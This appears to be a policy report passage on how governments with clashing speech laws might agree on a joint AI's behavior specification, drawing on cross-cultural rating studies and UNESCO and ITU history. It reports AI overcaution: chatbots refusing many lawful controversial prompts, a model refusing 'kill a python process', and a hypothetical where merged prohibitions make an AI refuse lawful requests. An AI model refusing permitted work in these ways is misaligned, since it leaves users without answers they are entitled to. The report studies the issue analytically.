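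Blasphemy divides states more sharply. When Pakistan ratified the Covenant in 2010, it said it would apply Article 19 only as far as its constitution and Sharia law allowed. It withdrew that reservation a year later after other governments objected, but insulting the Prophet Muhammad still carries the death penalty there. In July 2023, after people burned copies of the Quran in Sweden, the UN Human Rights Council voted 28 to 12 to urge states to prevent and prosecute such acts of religious hatred. The United States, Britain, France and Germany voted against, but that December Denmark made it a crime to treat holy books improperly in public.

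Asking an AI to write a guide for teenagers about gay relationships would be ordinary in the Netherlands, but a 2023 law in Uganda punishes the "promotion of homosexuality" with up to 20 years in prison. Closer partners also disagree about insults to the state. German law punishes people who disparage the German flag, while the US Supreme Court has ruled that burning the American flag is protected speech.

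Public opinion is divided on the same subjects. The Future of Free Speech (2025), Mchangama's think tank, surveyed 33 countries in October 2024 and found that average support for free speech ranged from 54 to 88 percent. Support was lower and more divided for statements that offend minorities or the respondent's own religion, approve of homosexual relationships, or insult the national flag. In FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, Mchangama adds that fewer than half of respondents in every country accepted AI content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag. A cautious joint AI might therefore be easier to defend to voters than a new speech law, but that would not help a government whose constitution or purchasing rules conflict with such caution.

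### Allies disagree too

The United States and the European Union have been fighting over online content since 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on illegal content once they know of it, and European or national law determines what is illegal. The largest platforms must also reduce broader risks, such as those to elections. The Trump administration calls this censorship. *EU Parliament Committee Confronts US Visa Bans Over DSA, Urges Commission Action* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the State Department ordered American diplomats to press European governments over the law.

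In December 2025, the European Commission imposed its first major fine under the act, about €120 million, on Elon Musk's platform X. The fine concerned misleading verification marks, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, rather than any particular post. On 23 December the United States announced visa bans on people it accused of coercing American platforms to suppress American viewpoints. Those banned included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and the two founders of HateAid, a German organization that reports illegal content to platforms.

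The Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives followed in February 2026 with a 160-page report. In it, the committee accuses European officials of using more than 100 closed meetings since 2020 to press platforms to remove content about the pandemic, migration and transgender issues, according to Radio Radio's *A Strasburgo parte l'indagine sulle ingerenze dell'UE* (2026). The Commission rejected the accusations as completely unfounded. The US government has since announced that it will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In November, *Trump, Europe and the Battle Over Who Controls Free Speech* (Heinze and Tuters, 2026) still described growing tensions.

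The platforms in this dispute carry other people's posts, but a joint AI would write the text itself, on equipment all the members had paid for. That would probably make disagreements more serious, because an American official who calls European rules censorship would be helping to fund an AI that applies them. However, members of a joint project could negotiate its rules before launch, whereas the EU wrote its rules alone and applied them to American companies.

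The disagreement seems to reflect governments more than their populations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*. People in both countries most strongly supported making AI output accurate and safe, and were more cautious about correcting bias. Americans supported every kind of adjustment more than Germans did, including correcting bias, which the US government regards with suspicion.

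### How people in different countries judge the same answers

A survey about principles does not show whether people would disagree over an actual answer. Early datasets provided limited evidence on this. In PRISM (2024), people from many countries rated their own chatbot conversations, so they did not judge the same answers. The Aya red-teaming collection (2024) sorted harmful prompts in eight languages into global and local harms, but did not compare several countries' judgments of one output. DICES (2023) compared judgments of the same output across countries, using 119 raters in the United States and India and 990 chatbot conversations.

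Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalyzed eight datasets, including these ratings. They divided countries into four groups by whether people lean toward traditional or secular values, and toward self-expression or economic and physical security. Then they looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. In DICES, 13.1 percent of the conversations met that test. The Indian raters alone objected to 107 of them and the American raters alone to 23. In DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-generated images rated by 636 people, 13.9 percent of the images with enough ratings to compare met it.

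These figures depend on the method. When Saakyan and colleagues required stronger statistical evidence, the share across all datasets fell to about 3 percent. The DIVE raters came from many countries but all lived in Britain or the United States, so they may have resembled one another more than people who had stayed in their home countries. Overall, cultural background explained about 5 percent of the variation between raters, roughly as much as age, gender and ethnicity did.

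Much of the disagreement is between people who share a country. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among the same four answers to everyday requests. Preferences varied widely within every country, though the requests were about topics such as travel and writing, not refusals. Even trained raters from one country can find sensitivity hard to judge. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), pairs of native speakers agreed only moderately on how sensitive an item was. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), Southeast Asian raters largely agreed on which items were safe or harmful, but much less on which were "sensitive". If a government asked the AI to respect "national sensitivities", its own citizens would apply that rule inconsistently.

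Some subjects cause more disagreement than others. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four AI answers. A model applying the company's specification matched their preferences about 80 percent of the time. The mismatches were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI did not break the results down by country, and every participant could read English, so the results probably hide some disagreement.

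*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same participants also wrote down what a good answer should do. The answer to one request, about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, became contentious without anyone having to ask for a refusal. Some participants wanted only the advantages, with no moral or religious commentary. Others wanted the AI to explain the Islamic context or point out the drawbacks for women.

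None of these studies surveyed governments, and a government's position can differ from its public's. Respondents in India and Pakistan were among the most permissive toward AI-generated speech in the 33-country survey, according to NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds*. A Pakistani delegation bound by the blasphemy law could hardly take such a permissive position in negotiations.

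### Refusing too much and too little

A model can fulfill a request it should refuse, or refuse one it should fulfill. Developers can make the first error less common by making the model more cautious, but the second then becomes more common unless the model also gets better at telling the two kinds of request apart. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill a python process", which means closing a computer program. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests more often may also refuse this one because of its wording.

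Explaining a lawful purpose does not always make a model more willing to answer. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt invoked legal authority. If larger models behave similarly, an exemption for judges and court translators could have little effect in practice, even if it seems adequate in the specification.

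Companies can reduce excessive refusals. In 2024, Mchangama's think tank gave six chatbots 268 prompts on lawful but controversial topics, and the chatbots refused more than 40 percent. A year later the rate was about 25 percent. But the think tank campaigns for free speech, and these refusals were excessive only by its standard. Members of a joint project would often disagree about whether a refusal was excessive, so they could not agree on the error rate.

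The easiest way to get every member to sign might be to combine all their prohibitions, since no government would then have to fund answers that it bans at home. Suppose nine members each prohibit a different 1 percent of requests. The AI would refuse 9 percent of requests, and 8 of those 9 percentage points would be lawful in any one member country. If each rule also led the AI to refuse an equal number of harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, it would refuse 18 percent, and 17 of those points would be lawful in that country. These numbers are invented, and real prohibitions overlap, which would lower the total. Still, the list could only grow as new members joined. Each government would also see the benefit of its own prohibition, while most of the people refused lawful answers because of it would live in other countries.

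If the AI instead refused only what every member prohibits, strict governments would think it refused too little. Germany, for example, would be helping to fund an AI that wrote propaganda for parties its own courts had banned.

The harm done by each error also depends on the subject. One useful answer about nerve gas could help kill thousands, so it may be worth refusing many innocent chemistry questions to prevent it. A rude poem about a flag does far less damage, so the same caution would be hard to justify. A combined list that treated every prohibition as equally serious would lose that distinction.

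### Could refusals follow local law?

Perhaps the members would not have to agree if the AI could refuse whatever is illegal where its user is. Online platforms already hide some posts in one country and show them in others. Each user would then face only one country's prohibitions, not those of all the members combined. An AI does need to know some local law. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who shows a model a picture of an e-cigarette and asks whether to pack it. In most places the answer is yes, but Singapore, Taiwan and India prohibit importing or using e-cigarettes.

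In the same example, the law that matters is the one at the traveler's destination, but the AI may only know where the phone is. Text also crosses borders more easily than luggage. A user in Texas can request a leaflet that is illegal in Germany and post it to a German forum a minute later. Many speech laws are also vague, and courts decide what they mean case by case. An AI that had to guess would probably be cautious, which would bring back the excessive refusals.

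Legality isn't always the standard people want, either. In another example from Hitzig and colleagues, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. On average, participants gave a negative score to helping him only with advice that stayed within the law.

Governments may not accept one another's local laws as grounds for an AI to refuse a request. In February 2026 Reuters reported, according to Jahangir, that the United States planned an online portal to help Europeans and others see material that their governments block, including alleged hate speech and terrorist propaganda. A government willing to build such a portal would be unlikely to fund an AI that withholds the same material from the same people. European members would object if the AI had to refuse health advice to gay men in a country that criminalizes them.

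The members could have the AI follow local law except where that law violated human rights. *DeliberationBench* (2026) includes a similar choice in its proposals for chatbots, which could draw on the views of a user's national organizations regardless of their human rights records, or only where those views are consistent with fundamental rights. The members would again have to decide whether a ban on blasphemy or on a political party violates human rights, but without such a limit, every member would have to help apply the laws of all the others.

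## How have value disputes played out at UNESCO and the ITU?

States with opposed political values have often had to write common rules, and two United Nations agencies have long records of their attempts. UNESCO covers education, science, culture and communication. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates the use of radio frequencies and publishes technical standards for telephone and data networks. Nearly every government belongs to both. Their members have negotiated over what the press may report and what governments may control, which is roughly analogous to bargaining over an AI's behavior specification. The analogy is limited because neither agency has to build anything that follows its texts.

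### Free news or balanced news

In the 1970s, four Western agencies (the Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most of the foreign news in poorer countries. A newspaper in Nairobi might get its reports about neighboring Uganda from London. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America called for a New World Information and Communication Order that would give them more news agencies and equipment of their own and more influence over how the world saw them. Western governments largely accepted that the flow of news was lopsided but feared that the proposal would help governments control reporters.

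At UNESCO's 1976 conference, the Soviet Union backed a draft declaration that would have made states responsible for the international activities of all mass media under their jurisdiction. No American government could have accepted that responsibility without controlling the press. The delegates postponed the draft, removed the clause, and adopted a declaration without a vote in 1978. It included language that each side wanted, calling for both a "free flow" of information and "better balanced" dissemination.

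UNESCO also set up a commission of 16 people under Seán MacBride, an Irish statesman, to study the problem. Its report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), condemned censorship, criticized the concentration of media ownership, and urged poorer countries to build up their own media. Members who disagreed could add comments to the report. Sergei Losev, who ran the Soviet news agency TASS, wrote that censorship was a matter for national law. Elie Abel, an American journalism professor, objected that the commission had seen no evidence that commercial motives necessarily harmed the flow of news. A joint AI project could also include its members' objections in a behavior specification, but the developers would still have to tell the raters which answer was better.

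The members had avoided a deadlock by using vague wording, but three of them still left. In December 1983 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO a year later. It accused the organization of politicizing its work, of hostility to a free press and free markets, and of poor control over its budget. Britain and Singapore left at the end of 1985. UNESCO lost the 25 percent of its regular budget that the United States had paid, then about 5 percent more when Britain left, and it cut programs and jobs.

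By then, the Soviet clause had been dropped years earlier and UNESCO had no binding rules on the press. The departing governments seem to have objected more to the organization's direction than to any text it had adopted. It is hard to say how much their departure was about values, because complaints about management were widespread and the Reagan administration distrusted much of the UN. Still, the episode suggests that removing an offensive clause from a joint specification may not satisfy a government that expects its partners to bring it back.

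UNESCO moved toward the governments that had left. It got a new director-general in 1987, and two years later its members adopted a communication strategy that kept the phrase about balance but added "without any obstacle to the freedom of expression". In practice they dropped the new information order. The end of the Cold War also contributed to this change, so the departures were not the only cause. Despite the concessions, Britain did not return until 1997, under a new government, and the United States did not return until 2003.

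Practical work continued throughout. A UNESCO program started in 1980 to help poorer countries develop their media outlasted the dispute. The United States stayed in the World Heritage Convention and in the UNESCO commission that coordinates ocean research and tsunami warnings.

### The later American exits

In October 2011, UNESCO's members voted 107 to 14, with 52 abstentions, to admit Palestine as a member. American laws from the 1990s prohibited payments to any UN agency that did so, so the Obama administration stopped paying the US share, which was 22 percent of UNESCO's regular budget. For 2014 and 2015, UNESCO cut its spending plan from $653 million to $507 million.

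This dispute was about who could join rather than what the organization should say, but it shows that a majority's decision can trigger a law in another member state, even when that state's government would rather stay. A joint AI project could face the same problem if its members adopted a clause that broke the American purchasing rules.

In 2017, the Trump administration announced a second US exit from UNESCO. The announcement followed UNESCO's decision to list the old city of Hebron and the Tomb of the Patriarchs as endangered Palestinian heritage, according to TRT Español's *Con denuncias de “sesgo antiisraelí”, EE.UU. abandona la Unesco por tercera vez*. The exit took effect at the end of 2018, so the United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021.

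President Biden returned the United States to UNESCO in 2023, and the country agreed to pay about $619 million in arrears. Euronews' *إسرائيل ترحب بالخطوة.. الولايات المتحدة تعلن انسحابها من منظمة اليونسكو* (2025) describes the return as part of a strategy to counter China, which had become UNESCO's largest contributor.

On 22 July 2025, the day before President Trump signed his order on "woke AI", the State Department announced a third US withdrawal from UNESCO, effective 31 December 2026. The department again objected to Palestine's membership, but also accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and a "globalist, ideological agenda", according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*. It cited UNESCO's focus on the Sustainable Development Goals as evidence of that agenda. Every UN member, including the United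 States, had endorsed these goals on subjects such as poverty and health in 2015. A member state could likewise sign a joint AI's specification and, after an election, denounce it as ideology.

UNESCO was better prepared this time. Its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said she regretted the decision but had expected it. Euronews puts the American share at about 8 percent of the annual budget. The earlier figures of 22 and 25 percent aren't directly comparable, because they were shares of members' compulsory dues and UNESCO now also relies heavily on voluntary contributions. Even so, UNESCO seems to have responded to the repeated American exits mainly by depending less on the United States.

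A joint AI project could hardly do this if the United States led it and supplied most of the chips. Its partners would also have to plan for policy changes in Washington, because the last three American decisions to leave or rejoin UNESCO each followed a change of party in the White House.

### The Dubai conference of 2012

The ITU's members met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty that set general principles for how international telephone networks connect and charge one another. When it was written, hardly anyone outside universities used the internet. Russia, China and many Arab and African states wanted the ITU to have a larger role in governing the internet. The United States and most European governments wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty, partly because they feared that rules on security or spam would give governments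 an excuse to censor content.

Hamadoun Touré, the ITU's secretary-general, had promised that the conference would decide by consensus. After more than a week of stalemate, the conference's chair offered a compromise package. According to Access Now, a digital rights group, the final treaty did not extend its key definitions to the internet, and its preamble included new language on human rights. A separate, non-binding resolution said that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance.

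The procedure then broke down twice. The chair asked delegates to raise their nameplates so that he could get the feel of the room on the internet resolution, then declared it adopted. He denied that this had been a vote, and *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012) puts the word in quotation marks. Later, as delegates debated the human rights language, Iran demanded a formal vote on adding a right of member states to access international telecommunication services. The amendment passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions, according to EDRi's *WCIT*. Several Western governments found this unacceptable.

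The two sides understood this clause very differently. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, traced it to complaints from countries such as Sudan that American sanctions could cut them off from internet services, so these governments saw it as a rule against exclusion. An opposing delegate replied that "human rights are for individuals, not for States", according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Western media treated the clause as a way to bring content regulation into the treaty. A joint AI project would probably face a similar demand, since any government that paid for the AI would want a guarantee that the lead state could not switch off its access.

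Of the 151 states that attended, 89 signed the treaty, according to Pepper and Sharp of the network company Cisco. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* says that 55 refused, but Index on Censorship's count of 55 includes states that only had reservations. India first backed the treaty and the resolution, then hesitated, according to The Hindu's *89 countries sign treaty, while nearly 50 refuse*.

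Terry Kramer, who led the American delegation, said his country could not join a consensus that extended the treaty to internet governance or content. Touré insisted that the treaty did not affect the internet at all. Touré had the better case on the binding text. The objectors had already kept out much of what they feared, as they had at UNESCO. But they also had to answer to politicians at home. The US House of Representatives had voted 397 to 0 during the conference to oppose government control of the internet.

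### Two treaties at once

The split that began in Dubai remains. States that joined the 2012 treaty apply it among themselves, while the 1988 version still governs relations with many of the others. Three expert groups have reviewed the situation since 2017. The last met six times, and ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that the group could not agree on what to do next or on whether having two versions was a problem. Some members said international law makes clear which text applies in each case, while others wanted one treaty for everyone.

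ITU members had trouble finding out whether anyone used the treaty's rules. Some surveyed telephone companies in their region and found none that did. A group of post-Soviet states surveyed companies in its own region and found that they applied the rules in their contracts. Some members wanted to revise the treaty to cover newer subjects, including AI, and others replied that a treaty was too inflexible for such a fast-changing technology.

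The post-Soviet group proposed a new conference where interested states could revise the treaty while the others kept the 1988 text. In June 2026, the European Union rejected both a new conference and any substantive revision (Council of the European Union, *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026*, 2026).

The split has done little visible damage, because companies can connect calls under private contracts whatever their governments have signed. The ITU's technical work also continued, and its members still share a single set of Radio Regulations, which they have revised several times since 2012. One likely reason is that states with very different politics all lose if their transmitters interfere with each other. This gives some reason to hope that states could agree on clauses in an AI's specification that protect every member from the same danger, such as a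 ban on helping terrorists make nerve gas. It is weaker evidence that they could agree on how an AI should describe a banned political party, because on that question a government may prefer no common rule to a bad one.

### Chinese proposals in technical groups

Other disputes at the ITU began in groups of engineers. In 2019 Huawei, Chinese state-owned telephone companies and a Chinese ministry proposed that the ITU study a "New IP". The Internet Protocol, or IP, is the set of rules by which networks address and forward data. Huawei said the existing rules could not guarantee the speed and reliability that remote surgery or holographic calls would need. Critics feared that a replacement would give network operators, many of them state-owned, more power to identify users and cut them off.

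The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body of engineers that maintains the protocol, answered that it could adapt existing technology to meet such needs. Several Western governments also objected. Because ITU study groups normally start new work by consensus, the opponents could block the proposal, and the deadlock left the internet working as before.

The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) still listed "alternative network models" among the issues likely to arise in Doha. The society, which supports the existing way of running the internet, opposed any model that would centralize control over routing and addressing in the ITU.

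In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The standards described uses such as police checks on people in public places and attendance checks at work. ITU standards are voluntary, but the newspaper reported that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy. It also reported that few human rights specialists help draft them. The ITU approved several standards on video surveillance.

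There was no walkout and hardly any public argument. The companies had an ordinary commercial reason to write standards that suited their products, so the standards aren't clear evidence of a political plan. But a standard that describes how to match passers-by against a police list makes such matching easier, whatever the engineers' motives.

The outcomes probably differed in large part because of who was paying attention. New IP threatened an established engineering body that had allies in many governments. People whose faces would be scanned had few representatives in the study group. In a joint AI project, governments might likewise fight over the wording of the specification while a few companies or well-staffed delegations write the instructions for raters. This is an inference from one standards body, and a project with nine members would find it easier to watch its working groups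 than the ITU, which has more than 190 members.

### What Doha decided about AI

The ITU's highest body, the plenipotentiary conference, meets every four years. In 2022 it adopted a resolution on AI, *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, which ties AI to telecommunications. By March 2026, the ITU's secretary-general had asked for more money and, in the *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, had reported work on AI standards, training and practical applications.

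The next conference took place in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. That July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, had said that finding agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Before Doha, the European Union said it supported the ITU's work on AI "within its mandate". The Internet Society also wanted AI studies to stay within the agency's technical remit.

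The 179 participating states nevertheless reached consensus. On AI, they agreed to promote its "secure and interoperable use", support international standards that make communication networks more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from it, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). None of these priorities concerns what an AI may say, whom it should obey or what it should refuse, so Chinese and American officials could both promote secure AI without changing how their countries' models answer.

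IT-Online quotes only the ITU's secretary-general and the conference chair, who both had reason to stress harmony, so states may have argued over the wording more than its account suggests. Its list of agreed priorities does not mention a new conference on the telecommunications treaty. The consensus still matters, since states that oppose each other on much else continue to cooperate on technical AI work. But they reached it by choosing subjects on which their political values hardly mattered. A joint project could reach consensus this way only while it built narrow scientific systems.

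### Where the analogy fails

UNESCO and the ITU mostly issue texts that states can ignore, and even a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states keep the decisive role in negotiating and carrying out international commitments on AI, which are mostly soft law, meaning they are not legally binding. A government can sign a UNESCO declaration on balanced news without changing anything about its own press. Members of a joint project could not ignore a clause in this way once the developers had trained it into the shared model.

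Vague wording would be less useful in an agreement on a joint AI than it was in UNESCO's 1978 declaration. The declaration could leave "better balanced" news undefined because no one had to produce any. A joint AI would have to respond to its users, so raters and engineers would have to decide what a vague clause meant. A government might not learn what it had agreed to until it tested the finished AI.

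A split in a joint AI project would also be more damaging than the one in Dubai, after which states on either side could still telephone one another. The two groups would have to divide the project's computers, staff and perhaps the model's weights, and each might fear that the other would build a dangerous system first.

Some of these differences could make agreement easier. The United States lost little by leaving UNESCO, but a government that left a successful AI project might lose access to the most capable system in the world, which would give it a strong reason to accept clauses it disliked. A project could also begin with a few fairly like-minded members, while UNESCO and the ITU have to accommodate almost every government. The two agencies' records are therefore better evidence about how governments argue over values than about how often a joint project would fail.

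## Could AI ethics texts endorsed by both China and democracies serve as a specification?

China and the leading democracies have endorsed several of the same texts on AI ethics, but diplomats wrote them for governments and companies, and an AI needs more definite instructions. Negotiators for a joint project would still be tempted to start from one of them, because it would save drafting time and a government could not easily object to words it had already accepted. Most of the texts also mention human rights, human control of AI and fairness, which a behavior specification would have to cover.

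### What governments have endorsed

| Text | Date | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles | June 2019 | All G20 members, including the United States, China and Russia |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | All 193 UNESCO members, but not the United States, which had left |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union |
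| US-led General Assembly resolution | March 2024 | The whole Assembly, without a vote |
| China-led General Assembly resolution | July 2024 | The whole Assembly, without a vote |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | More than 60 countries, including China and India; the United States and Britain refused |
| Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

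None of these texts is legally binding. Natorski attributes the two refusals in Paris to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, although the British government said it wanted more about national security and more practical detail. He also finds that the American resolution in the General Assembly began with mostly developed countries as sponsors, while the Chinese resolution began with developing ones. Each resolution then led to its own "group of friends", one under the United States and Morocco and the other under China and Zambia.

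The General Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Its mandate called for a co-chairs' summary rather than a negotiated text, so the Dialogue was unlikely to produce clauses that a joint project could use.

A country's endorsement of the G20 AI principles may reveal little about how it interprets them. The G20, a group of large economies, took the principles from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019). The principles still ask everyone who builds or runs AI to respect "democratic values". China's own official values include democracy, so a specification that copied the phrase would not settle whether the AI may call China an autocracy.

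### How UNESCO's members reached agreement

The UNESCO Recommendation is the most promising candidate because it is much longer and more detailed than the summit declarations. UNESCO convened a group of experts in March 2020, and they had a first version by early May, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Government delegates negotiated over it in 2021.

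*Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024) describes intense negotiations over every detail. The delegates disagreed mainly about the role of states. Russia, Iran and some other governments wanted each state to keep control of its own AI rules, while mostly Western governments wanted universal cooperation. Natorski reports that Russia and Iran repeatedly tried to obstruct the talks, but every member eventually accepted the text.

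The first sentence of UNESCO's first draft recognized AI's "profound and dynamic impact" on societies and human lives. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which delegates approved that June, changed this to "positive and negative impacts". The new wording is hard to disagree with, but an engineer could not use it as a specification.

Other parts of the adopted text are less definite. It asks states to apply it "on a voluntary basis". It has no single definition of AI, on the grounds that a definition would have to change with the technology. Angshuman Kaushik, who summarized the text in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), thought it probably referred to military uses of AI but found the reference unclear. Its description of the equal worth of all people lists characteristics such as race, gender, religion and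 political opinion, but not sexual orientation, and ends with "any other grounds". That ending allows a Dutch official to interpret the list as including gay people and an official from a country that criminalizes them to interpret it as excluding them.

Still, the delegates kept some definite rules, which China and Russia both endorsed. The text opposes using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, in which a government grades its citizens' behavior. It also generally reserves life-and-death decisions for people.

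### Who may join, and on what terms

Some bodies that write AI rules admit only states with certain political values. The founders of the Global Partnership on AI, for instance, described it in terms of human rights and shared democratic values. UNESCO, by contrast, is open to nearly every state, and China has promoted the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on similar terms.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 such texts and bodies before states signed the WAICO agreement. They recorded each one's conditions of entry and scored how strongly its founding text emphasized certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. They then combined five of the scores:

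orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result can range from −2 to +3. All four bodies that required shared values had negative scores, such as −1.5 for the G7's Hiroshima process. The EU's AI Act scored −2 and WAICO +2. UNESCO's Recommendation scored +1, which Guey and colleagues interpret as a development agenda anchored in human rights. But the score may only reflect an emphasis on every principle, because the formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that emphasized all five as strongly as possible would also score +1.

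These scores are fairly rough. The researchers did not test whether different people would give the texts similar scores, and they had to base WAICO's score on China's stated plans. The formula also treats rights and sovereignty as opposites, although many governments claim to support both.

The study predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that WAICO would impose no political condition on them, and that few would belong to the Global Partnership on AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Asia Times (2026) described China's 28 partners as mainly from the Global South, which fits the first prediction. The Shanghai government's summary,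 *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), mentions the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered approach" but no political test. Laos has also joined the group of countries that support the G7's Hiroshima process, so the two camps overlap a little.

Restricting who can join a project can reduce disputes over vague wording. Members that all have independent courts and competitive elections will probably interpret "human rights" more similarly, though American and European officials still disagree about online speech. A joint project that included China from the start could not rely on that similarity. MacAskill's design would postpone the problem, because China could join only after the founders had begun. By then there would presumably be a specification, which China would have to accept or ask to change.

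### Turning clauses into instructions

Earlier research gives reason to doubt that shared wording would be enough for a specification. Guey and colleagues describe a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics guidelines that found broad agreement on a few principles but wide disagreement about what those principles meant. To test whether such disagreement matters for a joint AI, one could rewrite the shared clauses as instructions and apply them to specific requests.

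Many clauses in these texts cannot be rewritten as instructions for an AI, because only a government could carry them out. UNESCO's text, as *The Gender Code* (2025) recounts, asks states to encourage women's entrepreneurship and promote gender diversity in research. An AI helping someone with a tax form can do neither. The remaining clauses would have to be addressed to the AI instead, and the states that endorsed them never agreed on what it should do.

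Suppose a hospital asks the AI to run its intensive care unit overnight. If a new patient needs a ventilator and none is free, the AI is to disconnect whoever is least likely to survive, without waking a doctor. Suppose also that a police department asks the AI to write software that reads all residents' public posts and ranks the people most likely to organize an unauthorized protest. An officer will check the list before police visit anyone on it.

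The table applies four instructions to both requests. The first three are based on UNESCO's text, and the fourth on China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, under which suppliers of AI to other countries should "strictly abide by" those countries' laws. No government has approved these instructions, and the results are illustrative.

| Clause | Instruction to the AI | The hospital's request | The police request |
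|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Do not help anyone violate internationally recognized human rights | Unclear, because every patient has a right to life | Unclear, because governments disagree about when public order justifies limits on privacy and protest |
| Human oversight | Leave life-and-death decisions to a person | Refuse, and wake a doctor | No objection, because an officer checks the list |
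| Fairness | Do not discriminate by race, sex, religion, political opinion or similar grounds | Unclear if chances of survival depend on age or disability | Unclear whether a plan to protest counts as a political opinion |
| Sovereignty | Follow the law of the country where you are working | Depends on local law | Depends on local law |

The oversight clause comes closest to settling the hospital's request. It specifies a kind of decision and who must make it, so Chinese and Dutch engineers could test the AI and agree on whether it passed. The hospital could still argue that its doctors made the decision when they approved the ranking method, and UNESCO's text reserves such decisions for people only "as a rule". The members could remove this ambiguity with one more sentence, since they probably have no strong political reason to disagree about ventilators.

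The police request is much harder. A Dutch official could say that people will stop protesting if the police rank them for it. A Chinese official could answer that the state has a duty to prevent disorder. Both could cite human rights law, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects peaceful assembly but lets states restrict it for public safety and public order. Democracies could also disagree with one another, since police in some of them monitor social media before demonstrations.

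The sovereignty clause would give a definite answer wherever local law is clear, but only by letting each government decide. It is also the least widely shared of the four. UNESCO's version allows states to regulate data on their territory if they comply with international law, and that condition reopens the dispute about human rights.

UNESCO's rule against mass surveillance helps more than any of the four general clauses because, as with the ventilators, it names an act. Software that reads every resident's posts is hard to describe as anything other than mass surveillance. The police could reply that the posts are public and that the software singles out only a few organizers, but they would have to defend a narrower claim than "public order".

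Fairness would cause more trouble with other requests. Under UNESCO's text, AI should avoid gender stereotypes and contribute to gender equality, which could conflict with the American purchasing rules in the same way as China's measures against discrimination could.

The clauses also lack an order of priority. UNESCO's text states that its principles may conflict and recommends dialogue and impact assessments when they do. That is sensible advice for a ministry, but an AI that has to answer the police within seconds has no time to follow it. A usable specification would have to state whether privacy outweighs local law, and no text in the first table does.

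### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China have recently used different names for the same talks on AI. They agreed to hold the talks in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments described the talks in nearly identical sentences, but the White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

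President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and Chinese statements still call it AI.

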